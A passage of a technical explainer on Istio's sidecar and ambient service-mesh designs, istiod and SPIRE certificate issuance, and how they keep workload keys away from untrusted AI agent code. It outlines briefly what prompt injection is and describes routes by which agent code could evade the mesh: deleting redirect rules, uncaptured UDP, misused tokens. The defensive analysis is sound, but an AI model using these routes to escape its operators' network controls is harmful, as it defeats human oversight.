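# Sidecarless service meshes as a template for keeping credentials away from untrusted agent code

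## What does a sidecar proxy hold, and why can the application reach it?

A service mesh is infrastructure that secures and manages traffic between the programs in a large application. It gives each program a cryptographic identity and places proxies, which relay network traffic, between the programs. The proxies encrypt connections, check which program is at the other end and apply rules about which programs may call which others. Istio and Linkerd, two widely used meshes, are open source and run mainly on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

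In the original service mesh design, each program has its own proxy, called a sidecar, which runs beside it and holds its private key. Newer "sidecarless" meshes move the proxy and the keys into a component that serves a whole machine. Their designers mostly wanted simpler operations and lower costs, but the move also changes what can reach the keys. This matters to anyone who runs AI agents, because an agent may execute unreviewed code, which should not be able to copy a key.

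### A front end and a payment service

Suppose an online shop has two services, a front end that serves the web pages and a payment service that charges cards. Both run in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of physical or virtual machines, called nodes, that are managed together.

Kubernetes runs programs in pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as the smallest unit the system deploys. Each pod has one or more containers, which are packaged programs that the Linux kernel keeps apart from one another. The containers in a pod share storage and network resources and always run on the same node. The shop might run twenty front-end pods on a busy day and three on a quiet one.

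All containers in a pod share one network namespace, a partition of the Linux kernel with its own interfaces, sockets and traffic rules. Sidecars depend on this sharing. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the containers share an IP address and a set of ports, and can talk to each other over localhost, the address a machine uses to reach itself.

A pod also runs under a service account, which Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes as a non-human account that provides a distinct identity in the cluster. The front-end pods run under one account and the payment pods under another. Kubernetes can place a signed token in the pod to identify the pod's account.

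Suppose the payment service should accept calls only from the front end. Checking the caller's IP address is unreliable because Kubernetes replaces pods all the time and reuses their addresses. A new pod can inherit an old front-end pod's address, and until every node updates its records, the payment service will treat the new pod as the front end. In an introduction to mutual TLS, Istio's developers imagined a deployment of 200,000 pods, of which 0.25 percent change every ten seconds. If updates to the address records stall for five minutes, or thirty of these intervals, as many as 7.5 percent of the records could be out of date. The deployment is hypothetical and the developers were arguing for their own approach, but the weakness is real, because an IP address shows where a call came from and only indirectly who made it.

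### Certificates and mutual TLS

Certificates tie the identity to a key instead. A workload is the application running in a pod, not any proxy that serves it. A workload certificate is a short-lived document that contains the workload's identity and public key, signed by a certificate authority that both ends trust. The matching private key stays secret. Istio derives the identity from the service account, so all twenty front-end pods share one identity, though each has its own key.

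TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, normally makes only the server prove who it is. In mutual TLS (mTLS) both ends do. The opening exchange, or handshake, has three phases in TLS 1.3:

1. The two ends agree on cryptographic settings and derive shared keys, so that everything afterwards travels encrypted.
2. They settle the remaining parameters, including whether the client must identify itself.
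3. Each end presents its certificate and signs a record of the handshake with its private key. The other end checks that signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the authority's root certificate.

The private key never crosses the network, but anyone who gets a copy of the front end's key and certificate can pass as the front end from anywhere that can reach the payment service. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives this as the reason for keeping keys short-lived, since a thief cannot reuse a key after it expires. SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Istio uses SPIFFE's name format. SPIRE's keys last an hour by default. Istio's certificates last 24 hours, and Istio replaces them every 12.

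In Istio, istiod signs these certificates. It is the core of the control plane, the part of a mesh that configures the proxies and carries none of the application's traffic. Istiod can issue a certificate for any identity and reprogram any proxy. Istio's *Security Model* therefore ranks it with the Kubernetes API server, since an intruder who controls either one controls the cluster.

### What the sidecar does, and what is in its memory

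In Kubernetes, a sidecar is a second container in a pod that adds a function, such as logging or security, without changes to the main program. Many engineers first encountered sidecars as proxies, and Kubernetes (2025) credits Istio and Linkerd with making the pattern popular. Istio's sidecar runs Envoy, an open-source proxy, and a small helper called the Istio agent.

When a front-end pod starts, the sidecar first needs a certificate, and Istio's *Security* describes how it gets one. The agent generates a private key, which stays in the pod, and a signing request, which it sends to istiod with a credential, by default a Kubernetes token issued for the purpose. Istiod checks the token and signs a certificate only for the identity that the token proves. The agent then passes the certificate and the private key to Envoy through a local interface in the same container. It repeats the process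 before the certificate expires.

When a customer clicks "pay", the front end opens an unencrypted connection to the payment service. Traffic rules in the pod's network namespace redirect that connection to Envoy, which begins an mTLS handshake with the Envoy in the payment pod. During the handshake, the front end's Envoy also checks whether the service account in the other certificate is allowed to run the payment service, which Istio calls secure naming. This check stops an impostor who has diverted the traffic and holds a valid certificate for a different account. The payment pod's Envoy then checks its own rules, which an operator might set to let the front end submit a charge but not delete a record. If the rules allow the request, Envoy passes it to the payment program over a local connection.

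Neither program contains any TLS code or has handled a key. The front end benefits from the secret, but its sidecar is the credential holder, the process whose memory contains the secret. That memory also holds the session keys of open connections, the root certificates, the routing configuration and the rules from istiod. Envoy encrypts outgoing traffic and decrypts incoming traffic, so customers' requests pass through it in readable form.

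### What sidecars were built for

A sizeable organisation has dozens of services, written in several programming languages by teams with different habits. Without a service mesh, each team would have to add encryption, certificate renewal and access checks to its own code and keep the libraries up to date. *Building Secure Microservices-Based Applications Using Service-Mesh Architecture*, from the American standards institute NIST, recommends service meshes because they let an organisation define such requirements uniformly and enforce them "without making changes to individual microservice code".

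The separation also helps with repairs. Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan (2024), in *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications*, a draft NIST guide, give the example of Log4j, a logging library with a notorious flaw. A filter in the mesh could help limit attacks on that flaw while the application teams were still patching. They also count the one-to-one pairing as a strength, because each sidecar holds one identity and an attacker who breaks into it gains only that identity. Sidecars use more memory and processor time, since every pod runs its own copy of the proxy. Even so, most meshes in production used sidecars when the draft came out in July 2024.

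The danger here comes from outside the pod, and the sidecar works well against it. The attacker listens on the network, forges an address, or uses another service to call the payment service without permission.

### One trust boundary

An attacker could instead get inside the front end itself, through a bug that lets a visitor run commands in its container or through malicious code in a library it depends on. The sidecar's key may not be safe from that attacker, even though the sidecar is in a separate container.

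Istio's maintainers place the application and its sidecar within one trust boundary, meaning that neither has a dependable defence against the other. An intruder who controls the application can tamper with the proxy, through its administrative interface or by other routes, and can extract the private key. The maintainers therefore tell operators to treat a compromise of either one as a compromise of both.

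The application can reach the proxy's keys because the two share a pod. Kubernetes designed the pod as a group of cooperating containers, a sort of small shared host, and the sidecar needs that closeness to intercept the application's traffic. Chandramouli and colleagues write that because the proxy runs in the application's network space, an attacker who takes over the application container can easily get any key material the proxy holds.

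Such an intruder can send traffic as the front end, with or without mTLS, and ignore the rules the front end's sidecar was supposed to apply. If the intruder can also reach the pod's service account token, the damage can spread to everything that runs under that account. But the intruder gains no control over the payment service's sidecar, which runs in another pod and still rejects requests the front end was never allowed to make.

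Even without the stolen key, an intruder in the front end can call the payment service as the front end by opening a connection through the sidecar. With the key, the intruder can also do this from another machine, even after the operator has found and deleted the infected pod, until the certificate expires. With Istio's defaults, that could be most of a day.

For ordinary services, security reviewers have not been greatly alarmed by the weak trust boundary between a workload and its sidecar. In the summer of 2020, Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Istio, and four consultants spent 50 person-days on it. In *Istio Security Assessment*, Manning, Dileo and colleagues (2020) reported 18 findings, four of them high-risk. They rated this one "Informational", the lowest grade on their scale, with low impact. They still called the sidecar's isolation an important boundary, and wanted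 Istio to tie certificates to the sidecar with a secret the application could not read, but conceded that Kubernetes does not lend itself to that. Istio no longer asks operators to rely on the boundary.

Chandramouli and colleagues expressed a similar level of concern in the NIST draft, where they scored ten threats from 1 to 3 for impact and likelihood. For sidecars, they gave the takeover of an application container an impact of 2 and the takeover of a proxy an impact of 1. The application scored higher because its own developers must fix it, while a central team can repair a proxy by itself. The key did not affect the difference, since both takeovers compromise one identity. They set likelihood at 1 because they saw no difference between architectures. The scores are relative, so a 1 does not mean that the event is rare. NIST released the final version of the guide in October 2024 (NIST,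 2024).

These judgments suit a front end that employees wrote and their colleagues reviewed. Its code does what the operator intends until something goes wrong, and then losing one short-lived key is a small part of the problem.

### When the application is an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. Many agents write programs and run them immediately, and they read web pages, emails and documents by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, a hostile author plants instructions in such text, and the model may follow them. Untrusted agent code is code that an agent has written or chosen, and its operator must assume that it can act against them. If that code takes the front end's place, the reasoning of the previous assessments no longer holds. They tolerated a weakness that mattered only after a rare break-in, but nobody has to break into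 a container whose purpose is to run unreviewed code, so the weakness is now routinely exposed. Something similar has already happened on SAP AI Core, a platform for training AI models. Song's *Securing Istio* recounts how researchers at the security firm Wiz ran their own code there through the legitimate training process, took over services, and reached customers' private files and cloud credentials. The researchers were people and their target was much more than a sidecar's key, but like an agent's code, they started inside a container that the platform had agreed to run.

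The obvious remedy is to keep the key somewhere else. Istio's developers did this for ordinary applications in 2022 with ambient mode, in which a proxy called ztunnel serves all the enrolled pods on a node and keeps their keys in its own process, outside those pods. In *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive*, Jackson, Kohavi and colleagues (2022) put simpler operations first among their aims. They also argued that separating the proxy from the application is safer, because enterprise applications are complex and prone to flaws, and an intruder who breaks into one with a sidecar gets the keys as well. They were thinking of applications that might be broken into, whereas an agent's code may be hostile from the start, which raises the question of whether moving the credential holder out of the pod is enough.

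## How does Istio's ambient mode serve a pod from outside it?

Ambient mode divides the sidecar's work between two kinds of proxy that run outside the application's pod. Each node has one ztunnel, which works at layer 4, the level of TCP connections. It encrypts connections, proves workloads' identities and applies rules about which workload may connect to which. An optional proxy called a waypoint applies layer 7 rules, which govern the requests inside a connection. Istio's *Overview* presents the split as a way to adopt the mesh in stages, since an operator can start with ztunnel and add waypoints only where a service needs them.

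In the online shop, ztunnel can by itself enforce the rule that only the front end may connect to the payment service. Allowing the front end to submit a charge but not delete a record requires a waypoint, because ztunnel does not parse HTTP and so cannot tell the two requests apart.

Istio's developers deliberately kept ztunnel small. Istio's *Ztunnel*, a 2024 architecture document, says its main job is to get traffic to the waypoints securely, and calls its feature set "aggressively" small. The project's README, also titled *Ztunnel*, lists "terminating user HTTP traffic" among the things the program will never do, and also rules out plug-ins.

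The first ztunnel, released in September 2022, used Envoy, as the sidecars do. Sun and Howard (2023) explained in *Introducing Rust-Based Ztunnel for Istio Ambient Service Mesh* why it was replaced. A sidecar already took about 350 lines of Envoy configuration for one service with one pod, and the Envoy-based ztunnel needed far more. Each connection also had to loop through Envoy's chain of filters four times. The developers built prototypes in Go and Rust, and chose Rust because the Go version was too slow and too heavy. They ruled out C++ partly because it lacks memory safety, which prevents many of the bugs that let attackers read or overwrite a program's memory. Ruling it out was probably the most important of these choices, because ztunnel holds the keys of many workloads.

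### How a pod joins the mesh

An operator enrols pods by labelling them or their Kubernetes namespace, which is a named group of resources in the cluster and is unrelated to a network namespace. Suppose the operator has labelled the front end's Kubernetes namespace, and Kubernetes starts a new front-end pod.

The pod's node already runs ztunnel and a second Istio program, the istio-cni agent. CNI, the Container Network Interface, is the standard through which Kubernetes has plugins connect a new pod to the network. Every cluster has a main network plugin, which a cloud provider or another project supplies, and Istio adds a small one of its own. Istio's *Ztunnel traffic redirection* gives the order of events:

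1. The container runtime, the software that starts containers on the node, creates the pod's network namespace. It calls the main network plugin, which connects the pod, and then Istio's plugin.
2. Istio's plugin tells the istio-cni agent about the new pod.
3. The agent enters the pod's network namespace and writes rules there that redirect the pod's TCP traffic to three ports.
4. The agent contacts ztunnel over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Along with its message it passes a file descriptor for the pod's network namespace, which is a handle that lets ztunnel refer to that namespace.
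5. Ztunnel opens listening sockets inside the namespace, on ports 15001, 15006 and 15008, and starts a proxy task for the pod.

The plugin delays the pod's start until the agent has set up the redirection, so the application cannot open an early connection that bypasses the mesh.

If a pod was already running when the operator added the label, the agent detects the pod through the Kubernetes API server and then carries out the same steps from the third onwards. The pod's traffic was not redirected before then, so an operator who plans to run untrusted code should apply the label before starting the pod.

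Port 15001 receives the connections the application opens. Port 15008 receives encrypted connections from the mesh, and port 15006 receives everything else that arrives. The rules need some exceptions. Traffic to localhost stays inside the pod, and the node's health checks, which come from a reserved address, go straight to the application. Ztunnel also puts a numeric mark on its own packets. Song's *In-Pod IPtables Rule Injection in Istio Ambient Mode Explained* says that without the mark, the rules would catch packets ztunnel had already processed and send them through it again.

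These rules cover only TCP. Since version 1.29 the mesh also captures DNS lookups by default, but other UDP traffic leaves the pod without being captured, which is one of several gaps that hostile code could use. The rules also work only if the pod uses the node's own Linux kernel for networking, and some sandboxes for untrusted code don't.

The agent needs broad privileges to enter other pods' namespaces. Linux divides the root user's powers into units called capabilities. According to the agent's README, Istio has the agent drop all of them at startup and take back three, which cover system administration, network administration and raw network access. The application pod needs none of these. When sidecar mode runs without the agent, every application pod needs a setup container with the network administration capability, so ambient mode moves that privilege out of the pod as well.

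### A socket in another namespace

Ztunnel can complete the last step of enrolment even though it runs in its own pod, with its own network namespace. Programs normally open sockets in the namespace they run in, but Linux sets a socket's namespace when the socket is created. If the program then moves to a different namespace, the socket stays in the original one and keeps working.

The kernel developer Eric Biederman (2010) described the method in a message to the Linux mailing lists. A process enters the other namespace, creates a socket there, and returns to its original namespace. His example was a home computer with a private connection to an office network. The office connection has its own namespace so that the two networks' addresses cannot clash, and the owner wants to offer a service on both. The owner could run two copies of the program, but Biederman expected that people would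 eventually want some programs to listen in every namespace at once, as ztunnel does with pods' namespaces.

A thread enters the target namespace and returns using the setns system call. Linux man-pages' *setns(2)* specifies that the call moves only the calling thread, so the rest of the process stays where it is. The caller needs the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability both in its own user namespace and in the one that owns the target namespace. It also needs a file descriptor for the target namespace, which another process can send over a Unix domain socket, as the istio-cni agent does.

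Zhu's *Deep dive into Istio Ambient implement cross pods hub by network namespace* follows these calls through ztunnel's source code. A ztunnel thread moves into the pod's namespace, runs a short function that creates a socket, and moves back. The code for moving back includes the error message "this must never fail", and if the move does fail, the program stops that operation with an error. This precaution is sensible because a thread stuck in one pod's namespace might open its next socket there on behalf of another pod.

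The socket still belongs to the pod's network namespace after the proxy leaves it. Serge Hallyn (2011), in *CLONE_NEWNET + unix domain sockets*, confirmed to a programmer that this behavior is deliberate. He wrote that some servers create hundreds of thousands of network namespaces and keep one connected socket in each, with no other link to the namespace.

A program in the front-end pod can connect to ztunnel's listener and send it data, as it could with any server. The connection gives the program no access to ztunnel's memory, because a network namespace does not contain the memory of the processes that own its sockets.

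Ambient mode also removes from the pod the administrative interface through which an intruder could tamper with a sidecar. Ztunnel has such an interface, but operators reach it on localhost port 15000 in ztunnel's own pod. Istio's documentation lists the open sockets in a sample application pod, and the list does not include that port.

### From the front end to the payment service

Suppose the front-end pod is on one node, the payment pod is on another, and neither service has a waypoint. A customer clicks "pay".

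The front end, which has no key, opens an ordinary TCP connection to the payment service and writes the request into it unencrypted. Rules in the front end's network namespace redirect the connection to port 15001, where the local ztunnel accepts it.

Ztunnel now has the plaintext too, but treats it as a string of bytes. It gets the connection's original destination from the kernel and looks it up in a table received from istiod. Sun and Howard printed a sample entry, which lists a pod's IP address, service account and node, and whether the pod accepts encrypted mesh connections. If the destination is unknown or outside the mesh, ztunnel passes the connection through unchanged. The payment service is in the mesh, so ztunnel chooses one of its pods and prepares to connect.

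To connect to the payment service on the front end's behalf, ztunnel needs the front end's workload certificate and private key, which it holds in its own memory. Istio's *Ambient data plane* stresses that ztunnel never uses its own identity for connections between workloads. It has a separate certificate for each service account it serves on the node, and istiod is supposed to refuse it certificates for any others. To the payment service's side, the connection appears to come from the front end itself.

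The encrypted connection uses a protocol called HBONE, short for HTTP-Based Overlay Network Environment. As Istio's *HBONE* explains, the name is specific to Istio but the parts are standard:

- Mutual TLS secures the connection.
- HTTP CONNECT, a request that web browsers also use to ask a proxy for a raw connection, names the destination.
- HTTP/2 lets many application connections share one encrypted connection.

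The application's data travels inside the tunnel unchanged. The proxies can pass information about a connection in the headers of the CONNECT request rather than in the application's request. Ztunnel accepts only TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol.

The sending ztunnel addresses the tunnel to port 15008 on the payment pod, although the receiving ztunnel answers it, not a program in the pod. The receiving ztunnel serves many pods, so it must choose which certificate to present before it can finish the handshake. It chooses based on the connection's destination address, which would not identify the pod if the tunnel were sent to the ztunnel's own address. Web servers that host many sites choose a certificate using a field in which the client names the site it wants, but the standard does not allow IP addresses in that field, and Istio had only an IP address to put there.

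The sending ztunnel opens the tunnel through the front-end pod's network namespace, so the packets leave the pod with the pod's own address, already encrypted, and stay encrypted between the nodes.

When the packets reach the payment pod's namespace, its rules redirect them to port 15008, where the second node's ztunnel is listening. The ztunnel completes the handshake with the payment service's key and requires the caller to have a valid mesh identity. It reads the destination from the CONNECT request and checks the layer 4 rules, such as the one that admits only the front end. If those rules allow the connection, the ztunnel opens an ordinary connection to the payment program, with the front end's IP address as the apparent source, and copies data in both directions. The payment program receives plaintext and, like the front end, has never had a key.

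Both ztunnels can therefore read the customer's request, just as two sidecars could. If the front end and the payment program encrypted their traffic themselves, the ztunnels would get only ciphertext, because ztunnel copies whatever bytes it receives. ztunnel logs less than it can read. A sample log entry in the project's README lists the addresses and names at both ends, the caller's identity, the 67 bytes sent, the 490 received and the duration of 13 milliseconds. It doesn't include a web address or anything about the request's content.

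If the two pods share a node, the connection still passes through ztunnel, which applies the same layer 4 rules. Istio's architecture document describes a shortcut here: ztunnel handles the outgoing connection directly as an incoming one, so one process acts for both the caller and the service.

By default, ztunnel also accepts unencrypted connections on port 15006 so that programs outside the mesh can still call programs inside it, including the enrolled payment service. Those callers have no identity that ztunnel can check. An operator who wants to admit only the front end must set a rule that requires an identity, and ztunnel then refuses plaintext.

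### With a waypoint in the path

To stop the front end from deleting payment records, the operator adds a waypoint for the payment service. A waypoint is an Envoy proxy that runs in its own pod, and each Kubernetes namespace typically has one waypoint deployment. The waypoint can run on any node, and operators can upgrade it or add copies without touching the applications.

The front end's ztunnel learns from istiod that the payment service has a waypoint, so it opens its HBONE tunnel to the waypoint instead of to a payment pod. The waypoint decrypts the traffic, reads the HTTP request and applies the layer 7 rules. If the rules allow the request, the waypoint chooses a payment pod and sends the request through a second HBONE tunnel to that pod's ztunnel. That ztunnel rejects any tunnel that doesn't come from the waypoint, so the front end cannot bypass the waypoint by calling a payment pod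 over HBONE.

On this route, the following processes handle the request in turn:

| Process | What it sees | Mesh private keys in its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end program | The whole request | None |
| Ztunnel on the front end's node | Plaintext bytes, which it does not parse | The front end's, and those of the other service accounts it serves |
| Waypoint | The whole HTTP request | Its own |
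| Ztunnel on the payment service's node | Plaintext bytes, which it does not parse | The payment service's, and those of the other service accounts it serves |
| Payment program | The whole request | None |

The waypoint receives the front end's identity from the first tunnel and uses its own identity for the second, so it does not need the front end's key. As a result, the second tunnel does not identify the original caller to the payment program. Since version 1.30, released in May 2026, operators can have the waypoint add the caller's identity to the request in a header, replacing any value the caller put there. This option is off by default.

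Traffic from outside the mesh does not pass through the waypoint, because an unenrolled program calls the payment pod directly. The rule that requires an identity is therefore needed here too. Bugs in Istio can also let traffic bypass waypoints. Version 1.31 fixed one that let traffic from entry gateways bypass both the waypoints and the authorization rules when the service ran in another cluster on a different network.

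### Why the rules went back into the pod

Ambient mode originally put nothing in the application's network namespace. In the design Istio announced in 2022 and released as an alpha in early 2023, the istio-cni agent wrote its rules in the host node's network namespace. A packet left the front-end pod unencrypted and entered the host's namespace, where the rules diverted it into ztunnel's pod.

The cluster's main network plugin also writes its rules in the host's namespace, which caused problems. When Istio's developers announced a replacement, they described two kinds of conflict. The plugin's settings could interfere with Istio's and disrupt traffic. Worse for security, installing Istio could disable an operator's existing network policies. These are Kubernetes rules about which pods may exchange traffic, and the main plugin usually enforces them.

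Users wanted to run ambient mode on their laptops, on Amazon's and Red Hat's platforms, and with network plugins such as Cilium and Calico. Support for any Kubernetes cluster became the main requirement for moving ambient mode from alpha to beta. The developers could have written special code for each popular plugin, but there were too many, and some did not route packets through the host's namespace at all. They also considered eBPF, which loads small programs into the Linux kernel, but it would have had the same problem because there is no standard way for two projects to chain such programs safely.

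Sidecars never had this problem, because their redirection rules are in the pod's network namespace. The main plugin gets packets to and from the pod and does not depend on what happens to them inside. Engineers at Solo.io realised that ambient mode could put its rules in the same place if ztunnel could listen there while running outside the pod. The developers wrote that, to the rest of the node, "it looks like there is a sidecar proxy inside the pod". They built a prototype, tested it on the large cloud providers' Kubernetes services and contributed it to Istio in late 2023. It became the default for ambient mode in version 1.21.

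Since Istio 1.21, ztunnel's listening sockets and the redirection rules have been inside the pod's network namespace, while the ztunnel process, its memory and its private keys have stayed outside the pod. An application that can see every socket and rule in its namespace still cannot read the keys from there.

Istio made this change for compatibility, and it has little downside for ordinary applications, but it weakens the protection against untrusted code. Under the old design, the redirection rules were in the host's namespace, where code in a pod could not edit them. Now they are in the pod's namespace, and the pod's code cannot edit them only because it lacks the network administration capability. Kubernetes does not normally give containers this capability, and ambient mode does not require it. But if an operator grants it to an agent's container, perhaps so that the agent can set up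 a private network, the agent's code can delete the rules and send its traffic around ztunnel.

An agent whose traffic bypassed ztunnel would not get a key by doing so. Its connections would reach the payment service without an identity, and a rule that requires one would block them. The more serious problem is that the agent could evade any restrictions the operator meant to place on its outgoing traffic. Istio's documentation calls redirection a "security critical task" because traffic that bypasses ztunnel can also bypass its authorization rules.

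### One process for every pod on the node

Sidecars separate workloads from each other as a side effect, because each Envoy is a separate process and the kernel stops one process from reading another's memory.

Ambient mode runs one ztunnel process on each node for all the enrolled pods there. According to Istio's documentation, each pod gets a new "logical proxy instance" with its own set of listeners, but this instance is only a dedicated task within the same process. ztunnel schedules these tasks on a shared pool of threads. The tasks are invisible to Linux, so it puts no barrier between them. If the front end, the payment service and an AI agent have pods on the same node, the private keys for all three are in the same memory.

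Ztunnel's own code has to keep the pods' identities apart by tracking which listener belongs to which pod and choosing the right certificate for every connection. Rust's memory safety rules out many of the bugs that would let data sent by one pod expose another pod's key, but it doesn't prevent logic errors. The separation is firmer on the network, because HBONE never mixes the traffic of different identities in one tunnel. The agent's connections and the front end's therefore cannot share an encrypted connection, even when they go to the same payment pod.

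Ztunnel also stores fewer keys than a set of sidecars would, but each key serves more pods. With sidecars, three front-end pods on one node have three private keys for the same identity. Ztunnel requests certificates by service account, so it needs only one key for all three.

In ambient mode, an intruder who takes over an application no longer finds a proxy with a key in the same pod. But an intruder who takes over ztunnel gets the identities of every workload it serves on that node, whereas a compromised sidecar would have exposed only one. Hostile code in a pod can attack ztunnel directly, because ztunnel's listeners in the pod accept any bytes the code sends. Ztunnel does very little with those bytes on outgoing connections, and the risk of attack is a good reason to keep HTTP parsing out of it.

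### Ambient mode in 2026

Istio declared ambient mode generally available, meaning ready for production, in version 1.24 in November 2024. Red Hat has since added full support for it in OpenShift Service Mesh 3.2, its commercial version of Istio. Support for use across several clusters came later and had reached beta by the spring KubeCon conference in Europe, according to InfoQ's *Istio Evolves for the AI Era with Multicluster, Ambient Mode, and Inference* (2026).

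Istio's 2026 releases kept the basic path through the pod's namespace but changed some details. According to the release notes for version 1.29, Istio now captures DNS lookups by default for new pods. The istio-cni agent also now updates the rules in running pods whenever an operator upgrades the agent. Previously, a pod could keep outdated rules until someone restarted it.

Version 1.30 made Istio's agent work with pods that use Kubernetes user namespaces, in which a process that appears to be root inside the pod is an ordinary user on the node. Operators running AI agents may well want that protection around unreviewed code. The release also added experimental support for agentgateway, a proxy designed for AI agent traffic. Version 1.31 let operators deploy agentgateway as a waypoint in place of Envoy, and send a chosen share of connections to a trial waypoint before switching over completely.

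Most of the changes to this path in version 1.31 fix bugs. Previously, the istio-cni agent could crash if two pods joined the mesh on one node at the same moment. The channel between the agent and ztunnel could lock up permanently if a pod was deleted just as ztunnel reconnected. The agent also treated pods that use the host's network namespace as candidates for enrolment, although they have no network namespace of their own for it to enter.

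In the most serious of these bugs, the agent could pair a pod with the wrong network namespace. The agent can find a pod's namespace by scanning the processes running on the node, and the mismatch could occur if an unrelated program was inside another pod's namespace during the scan. Ztunnel would then, according to Istio's change notes, proxy traffic under the wrong identity, even though nobody had stolen a key. A sidecar is much less prone to this mistake because it starts inside the pod it serves and doesn't have to be matched to it. The agent now checks that a namespace contains one of the pod's IP addresses before it enrols the pod.

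## Who decides which keys a node proxy may obtain?

Ztunnel needs certificates that name other programs, which a certificate authority should normally refuse to issue. A sidecar can prove its identity to istiod with its pod's token, but ztunnel runs in its own pod, so its token proves only that it is ztunnel. Istio therefore makes an exception for node proxies, and the limits on that exception determine how many identities an attacker can get from one compromised node.

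### Istio's node check

Suppose Kubernetes starts a front-end pod on a node that has not run one before. Istio's procedure for getting it a certificate is as follows:

1. The istio-cni agent tells ztunnel about the new pod.
2. Ztunnel generates a private key.
3. Ztunnel connects to istiod and authenticates as itself, with a token for its own service account.
4. It tells istiod that it represents the front end, and asks for a certificate in the front end's name.
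5. Istiod checks whether a pod with the front end's service account is running on that node. If there is one, istiod signs the certificate and sends it back. Otherwise it refuses.

All the ztunnels in a cluster normally run under the same service account, so istiod can't use the account's name to work out which node a request came from. It can identify the node from the token, because Kubernetes includes details of the specific ztunnel pod, which runs on only one node. Istio's architecture document says the check is needed so that "a compromised node does not compromise the entire mesh".

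Ztunnel requests certificates without waiting for traffic. Istiod sends it the identities on its node, and ztunnel queues a low-priority request for each one. If a connection needs a certificate that hasn't arrived yet, ztunnel requests it immediately. Fetching certificates in advance saves time on the first connection, but it also means that ztunnel may already hold a key in memory for a workload that has never sent any traffic.

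Code in the front-end pod could try to skip ztunnel and ask istiod for a certificate directly. By default, Istio accepts only tokens whose audience field is "istio-ca". The token that Kubernetes ordinarily places in a pod is meant for the Kubernetes API server, so istiod rejects it. Unlike a pod with a sidecar, a pod in ambient mode has no "istio-ca" token. An operator could undo this protection by accident by mounting such a token in an agent's container or letting the agent's service account create tokens. If the agent's code could then reach istiod, it could generate its own key and obtain a certificate for its workload, so keeping ztunnel's keys outside the pod would no longer help.

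### The kubelet's limits

Istio compares its check to the limits that Kubernetes places on the kubelet, the program on each node that starts pods and reports on them. A kubelet needs only the passwords and tokens of the pods it runs, so the Kubernetes API server lets it read only the secrets that pods on its node use, and create service account tokens only for those pods. Another set of rules, NodeRestriction, lets a kubelet change only its own node's record and the records of pods on that node.

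Istiod's check depends on these rules because istiod relies on Kubernetes' records of where pods run. If a thief with a stolen kubelet credential could add a record that placed a payment pod on that kubelet's node, istiod would sign a payment certificate for the node's ztunnel. NodeRestriction blocks the direct way of doing this by letting a kubelet create records only for pods that the node runs from its own local files, and those records cannot name a service account.

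The thief could instead try to attract a real payment pod. Kubernetes can use a node's labels to decide where to place pods, and a kubelet can change many of its own node's labels. But kubelets cannot add or change labels with the reserved prefix `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`. An operator can use such a label to confine payment pods to trusted machines, and so keep the payment key off any node that runs untrusted agent code.

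The API server, which every Kubernetes cluster has, enforces the kubelet's limits. Istio's limit is less fixed because it has to be enforced by whichever certificate authority the operator has connected. Istio requires any alternative authority used with ztunnel to reject requests for identities that are not on the node, but an operator who replaces istiod's authority must make sure the new one does this.

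### An outside signer

Organisations that already have a certificate authority often want the mesh to use it. A program called istio-csr lets them do this by replacing istiod's built-in authority and passing requests to cert-manager, a widely used Kubernetes tool that obtains certificates from public and private issuers.

Version 0.12.0 of istio-csr added support for ambient mode. Venafi, a certificate-management company, explained the change when ambient mode reached beta. The operator gives istio-csr a list of trusted node accounts, typically just ztunnel's. When a request arrives, istio-csr checks that the caller's account is on the list, then creates the certificate request as it would for a sidecar.

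In its explanation, Venafi does not mention a check on where the workload is running. If istio-csr checked only the account, a ztunnel on any node could obtain any identity in the cluster, because the ztunnels share an account. Istio's requirement forbids this, and istio-csr may well comply, but the list of trusted accounts is not enough to show that it does. An operator can check by using a test node's ztunnel token to request an identity that has no pod on that node, which the signer should refuse.

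### SPIRE and delegated requests

SPIRE, the identity software mentioned earlier, divides the work between a central server and an agent on each node. Microsoft describes the server as the certificate authority. Each agent proves to the server which node it is on, then fetches certificates for the workloads there. Workloads talk only to their local agent.

When a workload asks for its certificate, the agent inspects the workload. According to Cilium's *Mutual Authentication (Beta)*, the agent checks, among other things, that the pod is running on the node and that its labels match. Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager* adds that the agent sends its findings to the server, which compares them with its registration entries, the records of which workloads may have which identities. Each entry has a parent, which can be a single node's agent or a group of agents, and SPIRE gives an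 agent only the identities registered under it.

With a node proxy, the application never requests a certificate, so SPIRE needs a way for one program to request one on another's behalf. The SPIRE agent has an interface for this, which it offers only to local programs that the operator has authorised. Cilium, a network plugin that can now run ztunnel as its node proxy, used this kind of delegation in an older feature for mutual authentication. The Cilium agents on all the nodes share one SPIFFE identity, which lets them request identities for other workloads.

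Delegation weakens the SPIRE agent's inspection. When a pod requests its own certificate, the agent can examine the requesting process, but when a trusted program supplies a description of another workload, the agent may have only that description. A thief who controls the trusted program can describe any workload, and is then limited mainly by the entries the server has assigned to that node's agent. If the server assigns every entry to every agent, one node can obtain every identity.

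*Announcing public preview* (Aggarwal, 2026) introduced a version of Cilium's ztunnel integration for Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service, with SPIRE as the authority. A cluster-wide component, the Cilium Operator, helps register workloads with SPIRE, and their identities come from their Kubernetes namespace and service account. Neither the announcement nor Microsoft's documentation specifies whether the Operator registers an identity only for the nodes where the workload runs. Customers can't substitute their own authority, so they have to rely on how Microsoft has set up registration.

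### Where is Cilium's signing key?

Cilium can also issue ztunnel's certificates from its own certificate authority, without SPIRE. In Cilium's *Ztunnel Transparent Encryption (Beta)* instructions for version 1.19, the operator runs a script that creates this authority's private key and stores it in a Kubernetes secret called `cilium-ztunnel-secrets`. Anyone with that key can sign a certificate for any identity in the mesh, so it matters which machines have a copy.

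The instructions do not name the process that reads the key, but several details suggest that it is the Cilium agent, which runs on every node:

- The agent on each node makes a control-plane connection to the ztunnel on the same node.
- The secret includes a second key, which secures the connection between ztunnel and Cilium's configuration and certificate server. The certificate for this key is valid only for the name "localhost", as one would expect if the server and ztunnel were on the same machine.
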